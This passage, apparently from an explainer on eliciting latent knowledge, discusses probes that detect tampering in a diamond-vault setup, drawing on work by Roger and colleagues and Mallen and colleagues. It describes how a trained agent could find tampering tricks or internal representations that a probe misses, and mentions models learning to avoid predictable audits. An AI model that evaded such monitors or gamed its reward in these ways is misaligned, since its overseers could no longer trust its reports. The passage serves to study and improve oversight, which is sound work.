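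But 3.8% is an average over tampering that the researchers wrote in advance. An agent that tries many plans may discover one trick that the probe misses 80% of the time. This trick would get more reward than actually protecting the diamonds, so training would strengthen it, and the probe would report more and more safe diamonds as the agent lost more of them. Roger and colleagues did not put their probes under this pressure, and they recommend testing them against agents with an incentive to evade detection. Wang and colleagues found a first sign that language models learn to avoid predictable audits, which gives some reason for concern.

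If the probe reads the same network that is being trained, the agent can also earn the reward without changing what it does, by representing the theft in a way that the probe doesn't detect. Designers can avoid this by attaching the probe to a fixed copy of the predictor and having that copy examine each plan. The agent could still find plans that the copy or its probe misjudges.

Successful training may also leave the best probe short of examples, because it learned from failed tampering and an agent trained to avoid getting caught will produce few failures. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that researchers could train a separate system to tamper in a safe environment. To find out whether an agent's behaviour has improved, designers need evidence not used in its training, such as the results of opening the vault after a random sample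 of plans. If the probe's readings improve but the vault is empty as often as before, training has changed only the readings.

### What the labels leave open

A probe can find a concept that no sensor detects, but somebody has to choose the examples that define it. Those examples come from situations that people can check, where "the diamond is safe" and "people would conclude that the diamond is safe" are either both true or both false. The probe's labels are therefore a correlate of the concept, and the probe is a pointer built from them, much as a chick's concept of its mother might be built from movement.

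Such a pointer can pick out the wrong thing. In one variation, Roger and colleagues added a sentence to each story about the profit target, stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. Their best method then stopped working. They think the probe had learned to detect whether anyone would find evidence, rather than whether there had been tampering. The two went together in the inconsistent examples it learned from.

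Some methods use no labels until the last step. One of them, *contrast-consistent search*, looks for a pattern of activity that behaves as truth should, in that the probabilities for a statement and its opposite add up to one. In Mallen and colleagues' tests, this rarely led to a probe that followed Bob's mistakes. But it recovered only 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, and 15% when it learned from all the questions, even though learning from all of them was meant to be its strength. It also needs a few labels to determine which end of the scale means "true". The beliefs of any consistent person satisfy the same rule, so the rule can't distinguish the truth from what such a person would think.

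Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than other sources of information, as long as it makes its mistakes in different cases. An owner could then open the vault whenever the probe and the camera disagreed. But if the probe has learned what people would conclude from the video, it will agree with the camera in every theft the video doesn't reveal.
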